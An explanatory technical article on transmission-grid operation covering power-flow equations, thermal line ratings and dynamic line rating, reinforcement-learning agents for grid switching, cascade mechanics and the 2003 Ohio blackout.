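# Machine learning in power-grid operation: thermal line limits, cascading failures and safety assurance

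## How a transmission grid is operated and what a learned agent is

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the regions that use it. A transmission system operator, or grid operator, runs the network and is responsible for its security. Its control-room staff watch the flow on every line around the clock. When a line carries more than it safely can, they have to move some of the flow elsewhere. Otherwise the line may disconnect and its flow will shift to other lines, which may then overload. A cascade is a sequence of outages in which each makes the next more likely, and a severe one can leave a whole region without power.

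Since 2019, researchers and grid operators have tried to use machine learning for part of this work. They train programs called agents on simulated grids, where the agents learn by trial and error which switches to operate. Much of the research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of public competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched that year. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) introduces the task to machine-learning researchers who are unfamiliar with grid operation.

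### Lines, substations and switches

Overhead lines and underground cables run between substations. Inside a substation, each line, generator and transformer connects to a busbar, a metal conductor that serves as a common junction. Circuit breakers are switches that can interrupt even the very large current of a short circuit. Disconnectors are lighter switches that staff use to move a line from one busbar to another. Large substations usually have two or more busbars with a breaker, called the coupler, between them. The substation is a single electrical node when the coupler is closed, and opening it splits the substation into two nodes that can no longer pass power directly between them.

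Transmission lines run at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts because higher voltage reduces heating. The power a line carries is the voltage times the current, while the heat it gives off is the square of the current times the resistance. Doubling the voltage therefore halves the current needed for the same power and cuts the heat to a quarter.

Heat also limits the current a line can carry, because a hot conductor expands and sags towards the ground. The thermal limit, or rating, is the largest current a line may carry for a stated time and in stated weather without overheating or sagging too low. The line loading, written ρ, is the line's current divided by this limit, and the line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

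Grid operators have two further constraints. Voltage has to stay within about 10% of its nominal value, and generation has to match consumption at every moment. Operators judge this balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which is nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a deviation of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the entire grid. Their competition greatly simplified the job by leaving voltage and balance to the simulator, so the agent managed only the lines.

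### Why power cannot be sent along a chosen line

A grid operator can decide how much each generator produces and which switches are closed. It cannot decide which way the power goes. The flows divide among all available paths according to the electrical properties of the lines, and a simple formula captures most of the effect:

$$f_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the power flowing from node $i$ to node $j$. The angle $\theta$ is how far the voltage wave at a node runs ahead of or behind a reference wave, and $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from the magnetic field around the conductor. On high-voltage lines, reactance is several times larger than resistance and governs how power divides among the lines. At every node, the power coming in must equal the power going out. Together these conditions determine all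 the angles, up to the choice of reference, and therefore every flow.

Suppose three substations, A, B and C, are connected by lines of equal reactance, one between each pair. A plant at A produces 300 megawatts (MW) and a city at C consumes it. The direct line A–C has reactance $x$ and the detour through B has $2x$. The angle difference across both paths is the same, so the direct line carries twice as much power as the detour, 200 MW against 100 MW. If the direct line could carry only 180 MW, it would be overloaded no matter how much spare capacity the detour had.

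Engineers call this the DC approximation because the formula has the same shape as Ohm's law for direct current, although the current in the grid still alternates. The fuller "AC" calculation keeps what the approximation drops. Leaving resistance aside, the real power on a line is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{V_i V_j}{x_{ij}} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Setting both voltages to their nominal value, which is 1 in the units engineers use, and replacing the sine of a small angle with the angle itself gives the DC formula. This formula leaves out voltage variation, losses and reactive power, which is the part of the flow that swings back and forth between the fields of generators, lines and motors without delivering net energy. Reactive power still adds to the current, so the DC calculation can show an overloaded line as within its limit. For example, at nominal voltage, a line whose real power is 95%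 of its limit and whose reactive power is 40% carries about 103% of the permitted current, because the two combine like the legs of a right triangle.

People use the DC approximation anyway because it is linear and fast. The AC equations must be solved iteratively, which takes orders of magnitude longer. *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a search program at Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany. The program uses DC flows to screen tens of thousands of candidate configurations per second, then checks a short list with a full AC calculation.

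### Relieving an overloaded line

The cheapest remedy is a topology action, which means switching a line in or out, or splitting or joining the busbars of a substation. Opening one line can relieve another, as the same triangle shows with 150 MW from a plant at A, 300 MW from a plant at B, and 450 MW of consumption at C. Line A–C carries 200 MW and B–C carries 250 MW, with 50 MW passing from B to A. If the limits are 180 MW on A–C and 320 MW on B–C, A–C is overloaded, at ρ = 1.11. When the operator opens line A–B, the plant at B can no longer send power through A, so the flow on A–C falls to 150 MW (ρ = 0.83) and the flow on B–C rises to 300 MW (ρ = 0.94). Neither plant has to change its output. But the plant at B now depends on a single line, and if that line fails, its 300 MW cannot reach C.

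Splitting a substation works on the same principle but offers many more choices. Staff or software assign each connected element to a busbar and then open the coupler. A station with ten connections allows up to 512 arrangements on two busbars, and each further connection doubles the number. Westerbeck and colleagues cap their list at about 8.4 million arrangements for a single station, before combining stations.

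When switching is not enough, the grid operator pays to change where power is produced. In redispatch, it orders generators on the sending side of the bottleneck to produce less and others on the receiving side to produce more. Curtailment reduces the output of wind and solar farms. Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, is the last resort. The speeds in the table are typical orders of magnitude and exclude the time staff need to decide.

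| Measure | Cost | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a line in or out | Negligible | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Splitting or joining busbars | Negligible | Minutes, since several switches must move in order |
| Redispatch of conventional plants | High: dearer plants replace cheaper ones | Minutes for a plant already running, hours for a cold one |
| Curtailing wind and solar | High: compensation plus replacement energy | Seconds to minutes |
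| Shedding load | Highest, and it falls on the customers | Seconds |

Grid operators have a few other cheap tools, such as using transformers that shift the voltage angle to steer some of the flow, or cancelling planned maintenance to return a line to service. Changing the topology stands out because the switches are already installed and, by most accounts, underused. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) note in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that most topology research has dealt with line switching and neglected bus splitting, which is more flexible.

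### Planning for the next failure

A grid with every line below its limit may still be one lightning strike away from trouble. Grid operators therefore plan for contingencies. A contingency is the sudden loss of a grid element, such as a line, transformer or generator. The N-1 rule requires that the grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single element out of the N in service. For line flows, this means that for every line $e$

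$$\max_{o \in \mathcal{O}} |f_e^{(o)}| \le \bar f_e$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of contingencies, $f_e^{(o)}$ the flow on line $e$ after contingency $o$, and $\bar f_e$ the line's limit. A check of the intact grid alone goes by the name N-0. The N-1 check costs far more computation, one power-flow calculation per contingency, and a large grid has thousands of them.

In the first triangle, 300 MW flows from A to C. If each line has a limit of 250 MW, no line exceeds ρ = 0.8 while all three are in service, so the grid passes N-0. It fails N-1 because losing any one line sends the full 300 MW along the remaining path, at ρ = 1.2.

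The grid operator can deal with this before or after the failure. Preventive action changes the grid in advance so that the contingency does no harm if it occurs. In the triangle, a more expensive plant at C could run at 50 MW all day while the plant at A drops to 250 MW. Corrective action is taken only after a line fails. The cheaper plant at A stays at 300 MW until then, and the grid operator shifts the 50 MW in the minutes before the remaining conductors get too hot. This saves money during the hours when nothing fails, but security then depends on a person or an automated system acting correctly and in time. Westerbeck and colleagues use "corrective" differently, for measures that planners choose in response to forecast congestion, most of which are preventive as defined here.

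The time available to respond to a problem on the grid depends on the type of problem. Protective relays must clear a short circuit in a fraction of a second. These local devices measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker under set conditions. Remedial action schemes, automatic equipment that takes a pre-planned action such as tripping a generator when a defined event occurs, typically finish within seconds. Human operators take minutes to respond, and an ordinary overload usually gives them that long because metal takes time to heat.

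Planners do much of the work in advance. The day before, and again during the day, they forecast the flows, look for congestion and choose remedies, considering topology changes before redispatch. The manual search for a better topology takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and staff in Belgium aim for under 30. The learned agents in the competitions work on the control room's timescale. Their simulator advances in five-minute steps, and their task excludes the action of relays, which takes place within milliseconds.

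### Why grid operators want help

Control-room staff used to know what power flows to expect. Large plants near cities ran to a schedule, and the same few lines came close to their limits on the same winter evenings. With wind and solar power, flows now change with the weather, often over long distances. Demand is also rising. Projections cited by van der Sar and colleagues show consumption in the Netherlands growing by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable generation falls by about 40%.

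Congestion is already expensive. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) puts the provisional cost for 2025 at €3.07 billion, up from €2.95 billion in 2024. Wind, solar and other renewable plants lost 3.5% of their output to curtailment. In the first quarter of 2026 the cost was about €784 million, 11% less than a year earlier, according to the regulator's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026). Germany's four transmission companies nevertheless expect costs of €4.58 billion for 2027 and €4.87 billion a year from 2029, according to the regulator's *Prognose des Umfangs und der Kosten der Maßnahmen für Engpassmanagement* (2026). Their forecast is probably too high because it is based on studies of worst-case conditions.

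For the European Union as a whole, ACER, the agency of its energy regulators, reports congestion costs of €5.4 billion in 2025, up from €4.3 billion. In the United States, congestion cost $12 billion in 2024, according to draft federal figures reported by Utility Dive. The draft, the U.S. Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), places most of that cost in 5% of hours, about 440 a year. The European and American totals are not directly comparable because American markets build congestion into local electricity prices, while European grid operators mostly pay to relieve it afterwards.

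Better switching could save only part of this money. Of the German total for 2025, €952 million went mainly on keeping reserve plants available whether or not they ran, and switching would not reduce that cost. A growing share of the European total pays for voltage control, following the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Switching also usually leaves some congestion, so operators would still have to buy some redispatch, but they would need less of it, and at these prices the saving would be substantial.

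In 2020, Kelly and colleagues argued for learning because existing software could not work through the possible switching actions in the time available, so staff relied on experience. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because the Elia Group program can load, optimise and check a congested grid in under 15 minutes by searching afresh each time, without learning a policy in advance. This is fast enough for planning, where grid operators are testing it, but too slow for an overload that needs an answer in the next five minutes. A learned agent still has an advantage in those cases because it has done its computing beforehand.

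### What a learned agent is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment. For a grid, this means the line loadings, the output of each generator, the consumption at each node, the position of the switches and the time of day. The agent then picks an action, such as opening a line, splitting a substation or doing nothing. The simulator computes the power flows five minutes later and returns the new state and a reward, a number that rates the outcome. An episode is a run of such steps that ends when the scenario is over or the simulated grid collapses.

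The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written $\pi$. In most current work it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so as to increase the expected sum of rewards over an episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy $\pi$ produces. Because the objective sums rewards over time, maximizing it differs from picking the best switch for the present moment. An action that clears an overload at noon may leave the grid poorly prepared for the evening peak, and a well-trained policy should have learned to avoid that action.

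An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, so it is trained in simulation. RTE provides an open-source package for this, Grid2Op. In the first competition, in 2019, agents ran a test grid of 14 substations. An agent scored zero if the grid failed and otherwise got a higher score for keeping line loadings lower.

The agent learns to maximise a reward that its designer chooses. If the reward counts only overloads on the intact grid, training does not push the policy towards N-1 security. A trained policy responds almost at once, but its responses are dependable only in situations that resemble the ones it trained on.

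## Thermal line limits: how they are set and what happens above them

Grid operators calculate a line's thermal limit because no instrument can measure it directly. They take the highest temperature the conductor may safely reach, assume certain weather conditions, and solve for the current that would hold the conductor at that temperature. American engineers mostly follow Standard 738 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The main alternative is a guide from CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. Both use the same physics, but *Leveraging the Existing German Transmission Grid with Dynamic Line Rating* (2023) uses the IEEE version for German lines because it is more conservative.

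### The heat balance

A conductor warms up until it loses heat as fast as it gains it. At that point

$$q_c + q_r = q_s + I^2 R(T)$$

with every term in watts per metre of line. Here $q_c$ is the heat that the surrounding air carries away, $q_r$ the heat the conductor radiates, and $q_s$ the heat it absorbs from the sun. The last term is the heating by the current $I$ in the resistance $R$, which rises with the conductor temperature $T$. Setting $T$ to its maximum and solving for the current gives the limit:

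$$I_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q_c + q_r - q_s}{R(T_{\max})}}$$

Singh, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738*, apply this heat balance to "Drake", a common conductor 28 millimetres thick, with aluminium strands around a steel core and a maximum temperature of 100 °C. In strong sun, with the air at 40 °C and a light wind of 0.61 metres per second across the line, each metre of conductor at that maximum loses about 82 watts to the air and 39 by radiation, and gains 22 from the sun. The current can therefore add 99 watts per metre, which at Drake's resistance means about 1,030 amperes. The table changes one weather condition at a time.

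| Weather | Permitted current | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C, full sun, wind 0.61 m/s | 1,030 A | |
| Air at 30 °C | 1,120 A | +9% |
| Night | 1,140 A | +11% |
| Wind 1.22 m/s | 1,190 A | +16% |
| Wind 3 m/s | 1,520 A | +48% |
| Still air | 790 A | −23% |

Wind affects the limit most because it drives the largest cooling term and varies more than anything else in the equation. Added wind has the most effect at low speeds. Going from still air to 0.61 m/s raises the limit by about 230 amperes, and the next 0.61 m/s raises it by only 170. A wind along the line removes roughly 40% as much heat as the same wind across it.

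Singh and colleagues ran the calculation for 832 combinations of weather. On a night at 15 °C, a wind of 15 m/s raised the limit by 1,819 amperes compared with still air. Raising the air temperature from 15 to 50 °C lowered the night-time limit by 267 amperes in still air and 683 in the strongest wind. They assumed that the wind always blows straight across the line, so these are the largest gains wind can give.

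Singh and colleagues cite laboratory and field measurements in Slovakia that confirm the CIGRE version of the thermal model. The weather inputs are less settled because IEEE 738 leaves the choice of air temperature and wind speed to the user, as *A Comprehensive Review* (2024) points out. Two companies can therefore assign different limits to identical lines.

### What the limit protects

The first danger is sag. A 300-metre span that sags 8 metres at its middle is only about 57 centimetres longer than the straight line between its towers. Heating it by 40 °C adds some 20 centimetres, which lowers the midpoint by more than a metre because the curve is so shallow. If the conductor comes too close to the ground, a road or a tree, current can jump the gap and cause a short circuit. This happened with trees in North America in 2003 and in the western Balkans in 2024.

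On many older lines, clearance limits the conductor to temperatures well below those that would damage the metal. Watt and Van Dyke, in *Dynamic Line Rating on Overhead Lines*, mention lines from the 1960s with a maximum temperature as low as 49 °C. In the hot weather of the example above, sunlight alone would bring a Drake conductor to about 52 °C, so no current would be permitted on a 49 °C line.

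The second danger is annealing, the permanent softening of aluminium that has been hot for too long. Roh and Kim (2025), in *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment*, use an empirical formula in which strength loss begins at about 95 °C and depends on temperature and accumulated hours. A typical conductor loses 1–2% of its strength in 1,000 hours at 100 °C. At 150 °C it loses 10%, the usual threshold for replacement, within a few days. Sag mostly disappears when the line cools, but annealing accumulates over the conductor's life, and control-room operators do not see it happening.

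### How long an overload can last

The heat balance describes where the temperature ends up. Getting there takes time, because the metal has to absorb the extra heat first. If heat losses rise in proportion to temperature, which is close to true over the relevant range, the conductor approaches its final temperature exponentially:

$$T(t) = T_\infty - (T_\infty - T_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

$T_0$ is the starting temperature, $T_\infty$ is the final temperature, and $\tau$ is the time constant, which is the time the conductor takes to complete about 63% of the change from $T_0$ to $T_\infty$.

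For example, a conductor with a limit of 80 °C and a time constant of 15 minutes might be at 60 °C when a neighbouring line fails, adding enough current to eventually heat it to 100 °C. Its temperature is then $T(t) = 100 - 40\,e^{-t/15}$, which reaches 80 °C after $15 \ln 2 \approx 10.4$ minutes. With the air at 30 °C and ignoring sunlight, this corresponds to a jump in line loading from about 0.77 to 1.18. If the grid operator clears the overload after five minutes, the conductor peaks at about 71 °C and is undamaged. If nobody acts, it passes its limit and keeps heating. The line can therefore tolerate a brief overload but not a lasting one, and the time available depends on its initial temperature. Starting from 75 °C, it would reach the limit in just over three minutes.

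The 15-minute time constant is realistic. Roh and Kim assume that a conductor takes 42 minutes to complete 95% of a temperature change, which implies a time constant of about 14 minutes. Rabecq, Lee and Sun (2025), in *Dynamic Line Ratings in AC Optimal Power Flow*, note that conductors take 20 to 60 minutes to settle, while many operators now adjust generation every five. They put the heat equation into an optimiser for a 2,000-node model of the Texas grid, so that it limits each line's temperature directly instead of its current. This gave the optimiser more flexibility than steady-state limits and required little extra computation, but they assumed complete knowledge of the weather.

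Because a conductor takes time to heat up, grid operators can use emergency ratings. The normal rating is the current a line may carry indefinitely, and an emergency rating is a higher current it may carry for a stated time, such as 15 minutes or four hours. Starting from 60 °C, the conductor in the example could exceed its normal rating by about 42% for five minutes, 11% for 15 minutes or 3% for half an hour. Some companies also permit a higher temperature in an emergency and accept a little annealing.

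In N-1 checks, grid operators commonly compare the flow after a contingency with the line's emergency rating, which applies for a stated time. Staff have that long to take corrective action. Some operators go further and allow temporary overloads because automation will clear them.

### Static, ambient-adjusted and dynamic ratings

A static rating assumes the same unfavourable weather for a whole year or season. *Dynamic Line Rating Through Extrapolation at Nearby Spans in Comparable Environments* (Bare, 2026) gives the typical assumptions as an effective wind of 0.6 m/s, sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre and a high air temperature for the region. An ambient-adjusted rating replaces the assumed air temperature with a current forecast but keeps the assumed wind. A dynamic rating also adjusts for wind and sunlight, and sometimes uses sensors on the conductor to measure its temperature,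 tension or sag.

Estimates of the extra capacity vary a good deal. Tsuchida (2026), in *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*, gives gains over static ratings of 5% to 15% for ambient adjustment and 10% to 40% or more for dynamic ratings. That paper was written for a renewable-energy association and draws on material from companies that sell the sensors. Watt and Van Dyke, writing for CIGRE, give a more modest figure for dynamic ratings of about 10% extra capacity for 90% of the time. Tsuchida also reports that a system costing less than $1 million saved nearly $60 million in congestion costs on one line in Pennsylvania.

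Better data lowers the limit in some hours, though these get less attention. A static rating assumes bad weather, but not the worst possible. With no wind, a Drake conductor carrying its static rating of 1,030 amperes would settle at about 125 °C, 25 degrees above its maximum. Ambient adjustment can increase this risk, because it allows more current on a cool day whether or not there is wind. Tsuchida cites a warning from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry laboratory, that a line on a cool, calm day could run more than 30 °C hotter than assumed.

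Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, put sensors on its most constrained lines. On one of them, the dynamic rating averaged 50.5% above the seasonal rating in summer and 22.5% above it in winter. But for 2% to 3% of the summer, the dynamic rating was below the seasonal one, and before the sensors were installed, operators had no way of knowing this.

### Rules and practice

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made ambient adjustment compulsory in *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), usually called Order 881. Transmission companies must recalculate ratings at least every hour using an up-to-date temperature forecast, and must leave out the sun's heat at night. The order exempts lines whose limit does not depend on air temperature, for instance because voltage sets it.

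The original deadline was July 2025, but FERC has since granted several extensions. According to Tsuchida, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, announced in March 2026 that it was the first regional operator to have the ratings working. New England and California were due to follow in late 2026. New York and MISO, which runs the grid in the central region, have until 2028. Software is the main obstacle. A FERC commissioner who agreed to MISO's extension accepted that the delays were industry-wide and beyond MISO's control. According to FERC (2025), California's operator could already receive hourly ratings but wanted to coordinate the remaining changes with two market reforms.

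Dynamic ratings are still optional. FERC's *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024) set out a possible requirement for ratings to reflect the sun's position, cloud cover and wind forecasts. Commenters disagreed about how quickly to move, and FERC had not made a final decision by July 2026. FERC requires transmission planners to consider dynamic ratings in their long-term plans, and its June 2026 orders require regional operators to evaluate them when connecting very large consumers. Howland (2026), in *FERC eyes 'grid-enhancing technology' incentives*, reported in July that the commission was also considering financial incentives.

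In the European Union, a 2017 regulation on system operation leaves each grid operator to set its own limits on current, including the temporary overloads it will accept. Some operators already adjust these limits to the weather. *Uprating of 400 kV overhead lines using conductor temperature sensors* (2026) describes German lines at 400 and 220 kilovolts that use such sensors together with weather stations. Replacing a constant value for sunlight with its actual variation over the day raised the permitted current, mainly at night and in winter, but also raised the risk of overestimating how much current the lines could carry. In the period analysed, the lines would still have stayed within their thermal limits even after an N-1 failure.

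### Forecasting ratings with machine learning

Planners who schedule power stations a day ahead need a forecast of each line's rating, which depends on the wind at that line. In *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM*, Kim, Dvorkin and Kim (2025) trained a neural network to forecast these ratings for a synthetic Texas grid with 123 nodes and 255 lines. Its input is the past seven days of weather at every node and ratings on every line. The network combines information from earlier hours with information from nearby lines, on the assumption that neighbouring lines have similar weather. It predicts a range of ratings for each hour of the next day, so a grid operator can set the limit near the bottom of that range.

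The range comes from the way the training penalises errors. For a true rating $y$, a forecast $\hat y$ and a chosen quantile $q$, the penalty is

$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } \hat y \le y\\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } \hat y > y\end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.05$, the penalty per ampere is 19 times as large for overestimating the rating as for underestimating it. The true rating falls below the forecast that minimises this penalty only 5% of the time.

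Kim and colleagues trained their neural network on four years of data and tested it on data from 2021. Its 98% intervals contained the true rating about 96% of the time, so they missed about twice as often as intended. The usual statistical method had a similar error, but its intervals were nearly 50% wider. A single-value forecast exceeded the true rating about half the time, and the static rating did so about 3% of the time.

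In a simulated year of operation, using the forecasts instead of static ratings cut costs by about 0.8%. The single-value forecast, though optimistic, did almost as well as the cautious one. This result assumes that the simulated grid operator learns the true ratings in real time, so an optimistic forecast leads to some expensive redispatch but never to an overheated line. The "true" ratings were also calculated from weather data and the heat balance. The test therefore measures how well the network predicts calculated ratings, but not how well those ratings reflect the actual wind at the conductor.

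Bare, who works for the Belgian sensor maker Ampacimon, used sensor measurements to investigate that second question. He trained a neural network to convert a weather service's 2022 wind data into the wind that a sensor recorded at one span. He then applied the network to another span for 2023 and compared its output with measurements from a sensor there. The target was to overestimate the wind in 2% of hours.

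| Second span | Hours with wind overestimated |
|---|---|
| Parallel, on the same towers | 1.2% |
| 140 m away, slight bend in the line | 1.5% |
| 10.5 km away, parallel, open country | 3.5% |
| 1 km away, sharp change of direction, some trees and buildings | 4.8% |
| 15.5 km away, little obstruction | 8.4% |
| 17.9 km away, in a forest corridor | 23.9% |

The weather service reported about the same wind for the forest corridor as for the open span because its data does not include the trees. Bare concludes that forecasts need local sensors. His employer sells them, but the measurements support his conclusion. *Hyperlocal forecasting with sensor feedback for reduced uncertainty in dynamic line rating* (Barlet, 2026) reports a similar result from a rival vendor. Tuning an airflow simulation with sensor data halved its average wind error across 178 sensors, with the greatest improvement at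 sheltered sites.

Even the 2% target allows about 175 hours a year on every line. Small errors in the wind forecast also matter when the air is nearly still. If the forecast is 0.6 m/s and the true wind is 0.3 m/s, the rating for the Drake conductor is about 15% too high.

### What this means for a controller

A learned agent usually receives the limit only through the line loading ρ. If the rating is 15% too high, a line reported at ρ = 0.95 is actually at 1.09. The alarm, the agent's reward and any check that compares flows with limits all use the same rating, so none of them registers the overload. A rating that is too low is easier to find, because it causes alarms and unnecessary redispatch that someone will eventually question. An overestimate shows up only where a sensor measures the conductor itself, or when the line sags into an object.

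An agent that is good at using spare capacity may make overestimated line ratings more dangerous, because some of the capacity that looks spare will be on the overrated lines. Rating errors also tend to occur together, because one calm spell can reduce the cooling of every line in a region.

Roh and Kim show that wind farms complicate this further. If the wind is weaker than forecast, the line that carries a wind farm's output cools less but also carries less power, so the two errors partly cancel. On a line where the farm's output normally offsets the main flow, the errors compound because the flow rises while the cooling weakens.

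The simplest protection is to plan with a low quantile of the forecast and keep ρ some distance below 1, but this gives up part of the capacity that dynamic ratings were meant to provide. Agents are seldom trained to handle wrong limits. In Grid2Op, RTE's simulator, each line by default has a fixed limit that is correct by definition, so an agent trained this way never encounters a wrong one.

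## How one overloaded line can lead to a blackout

A small example shows how quickly a cascade can escalate once the first line disconnects.

### Three parallel lines

Three identical lines run side by side from a group of power stations to a city. Each has a thermal limit of 400 MW, and the city draws 900 MW. The table shows the flow as lines disconnect one after another while demand stays the same.

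| Lines in service | Flow on each | Line loading ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 MW | 0.75 |
| 2 | 450 MW | 1.125 |
| 1 | 900 MW | 2.25 |

The first outage adds 150 MW to each remaining line, and the second adds 450 MW to the last one. The time to respond shrinks even faster. The conductor from the previous section has a limit of 80 °C and a time constant of 15 minutes, and the air is at 30 °C. At ρ = 0.75 it settles at about 58 °C. After the first outage it warms toward 93 °C and passes its limit after nearly 15 minutes, which is long enough for a control room to act. If the second line disconnects at that point, the last one warms toward more than 280 °C and reaches 100 °C in about a minute and a half.

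Some relays can leave staff even less time, because they open a line when its current exceeds a set value, whatever the conductor's temperature. If the relays in the example trip at 105% of the thermal limit, the first outage makes both remaining lines disconnect almost immediately, and the city loses its supply. If they trip at 150%, the two lines stay in service and staff still have their 15 minutes. Both settings are realistic, since they applied to opposite ends of one German line in 2006.

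The N-1 rule would have capped the transfer at 800 MW, the most that two lines can carry within their limits. In general, $n$ identical lines with limit $F$ may carry $(n-1)F$ in total. A third of the corridor's 1,200 MW therefore stays unused as long as nothing fails. If each line had a 15-minute emergency rating of 450 MW, the grid operator could allow the full 900 MW, provided that someone removed 100 MW within 15 minutes of a line failing.

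After an outage, the operator has to make the grid N-1 secure again with the remaining lines. If a corridor of three 400 MW lines is carrying 800 MW and loses one line, the operator must halve the flow to 400 MW so that either remaining line could carry it alone. In 2003, North American rules gave operators 30 minutes to do this. Until they finish, one more failure can start a cascade.

### The general formula

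In a real grid the lines differ and form a mesh, so the lost flow divides unevenly. Engineers calculate the division with line outage distribution factors. In the DC approximation, if line $k$ disconnects while carrying $f_k$, the new flow on line $\ell$ is

$$f_\ell^{(k)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell k}\, f_k$$

where $L_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s former flow that moves to line $\ell$.

To find this share, imagine that line $k$ stays in service and someone sends an extra amount of power, $\Delta$, from one of its ends to the other. Let $p_{\ell k}$ be the fraction of this transfer that flows on line $\ell$, and $p_{kk}$ the fraction that flows on line $k$ itself. Now choose $\Delta$ so that it equals the total flow on line $k$:

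$$\Delta = f_k + p_{kk}\,\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{f_k}{1-p_{kk}}$$

The extra power that enters at one end of line $k$ now matches what the line carries away, and the same holds at the other end. Line $k$ therefore exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, just as if it were open. Every other line carries what it would carry after the outage, which gives

$$L_{\ell k} = \frac{p_{\ell k}}{1-p_{kk}}$$

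With three parallel lines, each takes a third of any transfer, so the factor is $\tfrac13 / \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$ and each remaining line gains half of the lost line's 300 MW. With two lines, each takes half, so the factor is 1 and the last line gains all of the other's 450 MW.

A factor can also be negative. In the second triangle of the first section, opening line A–B took 50 MW off line A–C, a factor of −1. Switching out one line can relieve another only when the factor is negative. If $p_{kk} = 1$, line $k$ is the only connection between two parts of the grid. The formula then divides by zero, because the outage splits the grid and no other line can take over the flow.

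The factors depend on the reactances and on which lines are in service, not on the flows, so software can calculate them once for a given topology and then test each pair of lines with one multiplication and one addition. But every outage and every topology action changes the factors, so the effects of separate outages cannot be added together. In the example, adding the effects of two separate outages predicts 300 + 150 + 150 = 600 MW on the last line, when the true figure is 900 MW.

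### What real cascades add

The formula covers only the real power on the lines. In an actual cascade, several other things can go wrong at the same time.

All the generators in a connected alternating-current grid turn in step, or in synchronism. The power that can pass between them is limited because, in the AC formula in the first section, the sine of the angle difference cannot exceed 1. Suppose the three lines carry their 900 MW at an angle of 20°. After one outage, the angle has to widen to about 31°. After a second, the remaining line would need a sine of 1.03 to carry the full 900 MW. It can carry at most about 877 MW at nominal voltage, so the power stations speed up and fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Voltages and currents then swing violently, and relays separate the two sides.

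Voltage can also collapse. The magnetic field around a line absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. For the same total current, the corridor absorbs one and a half times as much reactive power with two lines in service as with three, and three times as much with only one. Equipment near the city has to supply most of it, because reactive power travels poorly over long distances. When that equipment reaches its limit, the voltage falls. Delivering the same power then takes more current, which absorbs still more reactive power. Many transformers automatically hold up the voltage on the customers' side, which also holds up demand and adds to the strain on the higher-voltage grid.

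Generators disconnect automatically when voltage or frequency leaves a set range, to avoid damage. If the grid is already short of power, each disconnection worsens the shortage.

Relays can also make an outage worse. A wrong setting or a defect may go unnoticed for years because normal operation never brings the relay near its threshold. A nearby outage then pushes the relay to that threshold, and it opens a healthy line when losing that line does the most harm. A distance relay, which uses voltage and current to estimate how far away a short circuit is, can also respond to heavy load at low voltage as if it were a fault.

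Finally, control-room staff may not know what is happening on the grid. They rely on a state estimator, software that combines thousands of measurements into one consistent model of the grid. If the model omits an outage, every contingency check that uses the model will omit it too.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

A cascade that began in northern Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It started when three 345-kilovolt lines around Cleveland and Akron failed within 36 minutes. Each line sagged into a tree while carrying less than its emergency rating.

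The first line, Harding–Chamberlin, disconnected at 15:05, when no line in the area was above its normal rating. Hanna–Juniper followed at 15:32, loaded to 88% of its rating, as a nearby tree-trimming crew watched it touch a tree. More than 1,200 megavolt-amperes, the unit for real and reactive power combined, then had to flow to Cleveland over other lines. The loading on Star–South Canton jumped from about 82% to 120% of its normal rating, still below its emergency rating. That line had already touched a tree at 14:27, while loaded to less than 55% of its emergency rating, and had gone back into service automatically. It disconnected again at 15:41 and stayed out of service.

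The lines failed at such modest loadings because the wind was low and the trees were tall. Between 14:00 and 15:00 the wind at Akron's airport dropped from 5 knots to 2, so the conductors lost much of their cooling. The utility, FirstEnergy, cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry.

FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed at 14:14, and its staff did not realise that they were losing lines until about 15:45. One of the monitoring tools at MISO, which oversaw the region, still listed Harding–Chamberlin as in service, so it did not predict the overload that the loss of Hanna–Juniper would cause. A neighbouring utility noticed the overload on Star–South Canton and asked for 350 MW of relief through changes to scheduled power trades, unaware that Hanna–Juniper was already out. Investigators later calculated that this relief would have made little difference, because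 most of the flow was serving customers around Cleveland. In their simulations, disconnecting 500 MW of local demand before 15:41 would have kept Sammis–Star in service and prevented the line loss that let the cascade spread beyond Ohio.

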